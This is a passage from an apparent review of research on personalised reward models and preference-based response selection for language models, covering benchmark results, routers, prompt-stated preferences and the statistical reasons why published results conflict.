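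The high scores without user information also suggest that many of the preferences aren't very personal. Annotators rated the helpfulness of responses that met the criteria at 4.9 to 5.0 and that of the others at 4.3 to 4.6, so a general reward model can often pick the right response by choosing the more helpful one. Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores partly to an overlap between personal criteria and general quality.

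They report that accuracy on their benchmark predicts results after best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning better than accuracy on earlier benchmarks does. This is more encouraging than Rezk and colleagues' findings, but the same personal criteria served both to create the benchmark and to judge the final responses, which would raise the correlation.

In the later *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured how much a system could gain by choosing among responses the language model already writes. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 64 responses to each prompt and compared them with text the user had written. The prompts asked for headlines, paper titles, tweets, answers to questions, and explanations of recommendations. An ideal selector, which sees the user's text and picks the closest response, kept improving as the number of responses grew. The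 best of four general reward models captured at most 23% of that improvement, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets.

Their alternative is a small network with about 2.8 million parameters. It takes the internal vectors that the language model has already computed from the prompt, the user's profile and the response, and predicts how closely the response matches what the user would write. It learns from the texts of many users and has no user-specific weights. The network beat all four general reward models on all nine datasets. An 8-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on the same data did better, and a larger version of the small network, with about 30 million parameters, captured 45–94% of that model's gain.

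They also compared the network with six personalised reward models: PAL, VPL, PReF, LoRe, GPO and SynthesizeMe, which writes a description of the user for a language model judge. The network was competitive with these without needing any user's comparisons. The test covered only explanations of recommendations, because the researchers couldn't construct comparisons for each user on the other tasks. Those users had a median of eight recorded interactions, which is very little data for fitting personal weights. The result is a good reason to use a person's written history when comparisons are scarce, but it doesn't show that the network would match a personalised reward model for users with hundreds of comparisons.

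The ideal selector also exaggerates how much there is to gain, because it chooses by comparing each response with the reference answer. Of the 64 responses, the one closest to that answer by ROUGE-L, which counts words shared in the same order, was also the closest by BLEU, another measure of overlap, only 12–37% of the time. Part of the apparent gain therefore comes from chance matches with the reference answer's wording.

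### Describing the user instead of fitting a reward

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) measures the gain from choosing among different language models' responses, compared with always using the model that people like best on average. A system no better than this baseline would win 50% of the time. A router that uses only the prompt has a predicted win rate of 54%. One that also uses the user's preferences has a predicted win rate of 65%, so about three-quarters of its gain over 50% comes from using those preferences. This second router achieves the higher win rate while choosing models with lower average benchmark scores.

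The router chooses among the models after they have written their responses. Choosing beforehand works less well because the router then has to predict what each model will write.

These win rates are calculated from estimated preferences, not from the choices of people who saw the responses, so they can overstate the benefit of a personalised router. Suppose a user likes two responses equally, but the estimated reward gap between them has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A router that picks the response with the higher estimate will have a predicted win rate of about 55% against always using the first response, although the true rate is 50%. Shrinking the estimates towards the population average by the right amount would prevent this, as would evaluating the router on separate data.

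Zervas also finds that stating the user's preferences in the baseline model's prompt works about as well as personalised routing. A developer who can do this doesn't need to generate several responses and score them. Combining the two works better than either alone.

This makes a personalised reward model less attractive to developers as a first step, but they still need to learn what people want. Some users can describe their preferences directly, but others will need to reveal them through choices. A shared-feature model with understandable features could turn those choices into a description. For example, if a user has a high weight on brevity, the prompt could include a sentence asking for short answers. The fitted weights would still be useful for ranking several responses, or for preferences that are hard to put into words.

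Written preferences can contain a lot of information. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 people's past reviews and descriptions of products and books. Without further training, it made recommendations about as good as those from collaborative filtering, a standard method that learns from many users' choices, trained here on around a million interactions. Combining the two worked better still. Products and books differ from chatbot responses, and GPT-5 may have learned about many of these items in its original training. Still, a review contains reasons that apply to many other items, which are missing from a comparison that only records which response won.

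Prompts need the same testing as reward models, because a system that knows the user well can still mention personal details where they aren't wanted. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), users compared responses that drew on stored personal memories with responses that didn't. They preferred the response with memories in 43.3% of comparisons when the prompt encouraged cautious use, 38.7% with an ordinary prompt and 34.6% when the prompt encouraged heavy use. In the last case, they preferred the response without memories 49.3% of the time.

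### Why the results conflict

The most obvious difference between the successful and unsuccessful tests is how sharply users disagree. To see how much this matters, suppose the average user's reward gap varies from one pair of responses to the next with a standard deviation of 1, and individual users depart from that average with variance $T$. If everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model, the best possible accuracies are:

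| $T$ | Pooled model | Personal model with perfect knowledge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.8% | 69.1% | 2.3 points |
| 1 | 65.1% | 72.5% | 7.4 points |
| 4 | 61.5% | 79.5% | 17.9 points |

When users disagree only mildly, even a perfect personalised model gains just two points or so, because people make the same choice on most pairs and noise limits how well any model can predict the rest. A test needs around 2,200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, even if every user gains equally. Methods such as VRF gain one or two points on PRISM, which is about what this calculation allows, and many tests are too small to measure such gains reliably.

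Simulated users usually have much stronger preferences than real users, and they don't make mistakes. PersonalLLM can also create more users by mixing the reward models that simulate them. A mixture of eight reward models is exactly a weighted sum of eight shared features, so these users satisfy the main assumption of a shared-feature model. Their preferences should also be easy for another language model to learn, since a language model produced them. Success with such users shows that a method can recover preferences of this form, which is worth checking, but it is weak evidence that real users have them.

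Two experiments test this explanation fairly directly. Dong and colleagues ran the same methods on all three datasets and found larger gains where users disagreed more, though the datasets also differ in their texts and in how consistent the users are. The RBD experiment with planted preferences isolates the effect of disagreement better because it kept the PRISM texts and the amount of data the same, and personalisation helped only with the planted preferences. Sharper disagreement is therefore enough to make personalisation work where it had failed, at least when the embeddings contain the relevant information.

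The amount of data per user explains some of the conflicts between results, but not all of them. Barreto and colleagues' tests show its effect through their break-even point, and Dong and colleagues found that accuracy rose with more training data for the methods that could learn the preferences. But on Community Alignment, RBD's personal weights didn't help even the people with the most data. None of these studies has tested personalisation on a large group of real users who each made thousands of comparisons on varied subjects. TL;DR has thousands of comparisons per person, but for only a few annotators and a single task.

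Several tests have shown that the strength of the baseline clearly matters. One compared two pooled models on PRISM. Two others, the corrected test of LoRe and Cai and colleagues' test of VPL, each failed to reproduce a reported advantage. Rezk and colleagues blame the conflicting claims on released code that doesn't reproduce published results, missing pooled baselines, and papers using different datasets.

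The least tested explanation is that frozen embeddings don't contain what people disagree about. Barreto and colleagues' evidence for it comes only from artificial users. Training the whole network on Community Alignment, once with the real rater IDs and once with the IDs shuffled, would test it on real people.
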